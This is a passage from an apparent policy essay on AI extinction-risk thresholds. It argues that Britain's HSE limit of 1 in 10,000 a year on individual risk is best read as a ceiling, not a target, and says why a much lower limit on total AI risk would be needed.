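The first number proposed as a threshold for AI could become permanent. HSE's limits on individual risk have not changed since 1988, even though Barnes proposed a stricter one. Participants at the AI Action Summit warned that precise probabilities can hide the value judgments behind them, and wanted governments, developers, civil society and the public to take part in setting thresholds. It would help to present the public with several figures from the start, including Barnes's and some limits on large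 accidents, and to explain what each one measures.

HSE's numbers are most defensible as a ceiling. Britain will not normally let a plant impose a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year on a single neighbour. It would be odd to let an AI company impose that risk on everyone at once, when the harm would be much greater and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Someone could argue that AI's benefits justify an exception, but they would have to make that argument openly.

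A ceiling can also work with poor estimates, as long as the risk is far above it. If the best available estimate of the yearly chance of extinction were 1%, it would be a hundred times the ceiling. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the ceiling. If the estimate were close to the ceiling, an error of that size could change whether the risk was judged tolerable, so a regulator could not rely on the estimate alone.

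The ceiling does not justify risks below it. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean about a 1% chance of extinction within a century and 800,000 expected deaths in the first year alone. Companies might still treat the figure as permission, much as nuclear operators came to treat the regulator's benchmarks as targets. A government that adopted 1 in 10,000 as a ceiling would therefore need a much lower limit for the total risk from all AI systems, and it would have to justify that limit without relying on precedents from the chemical and nuclear industries.
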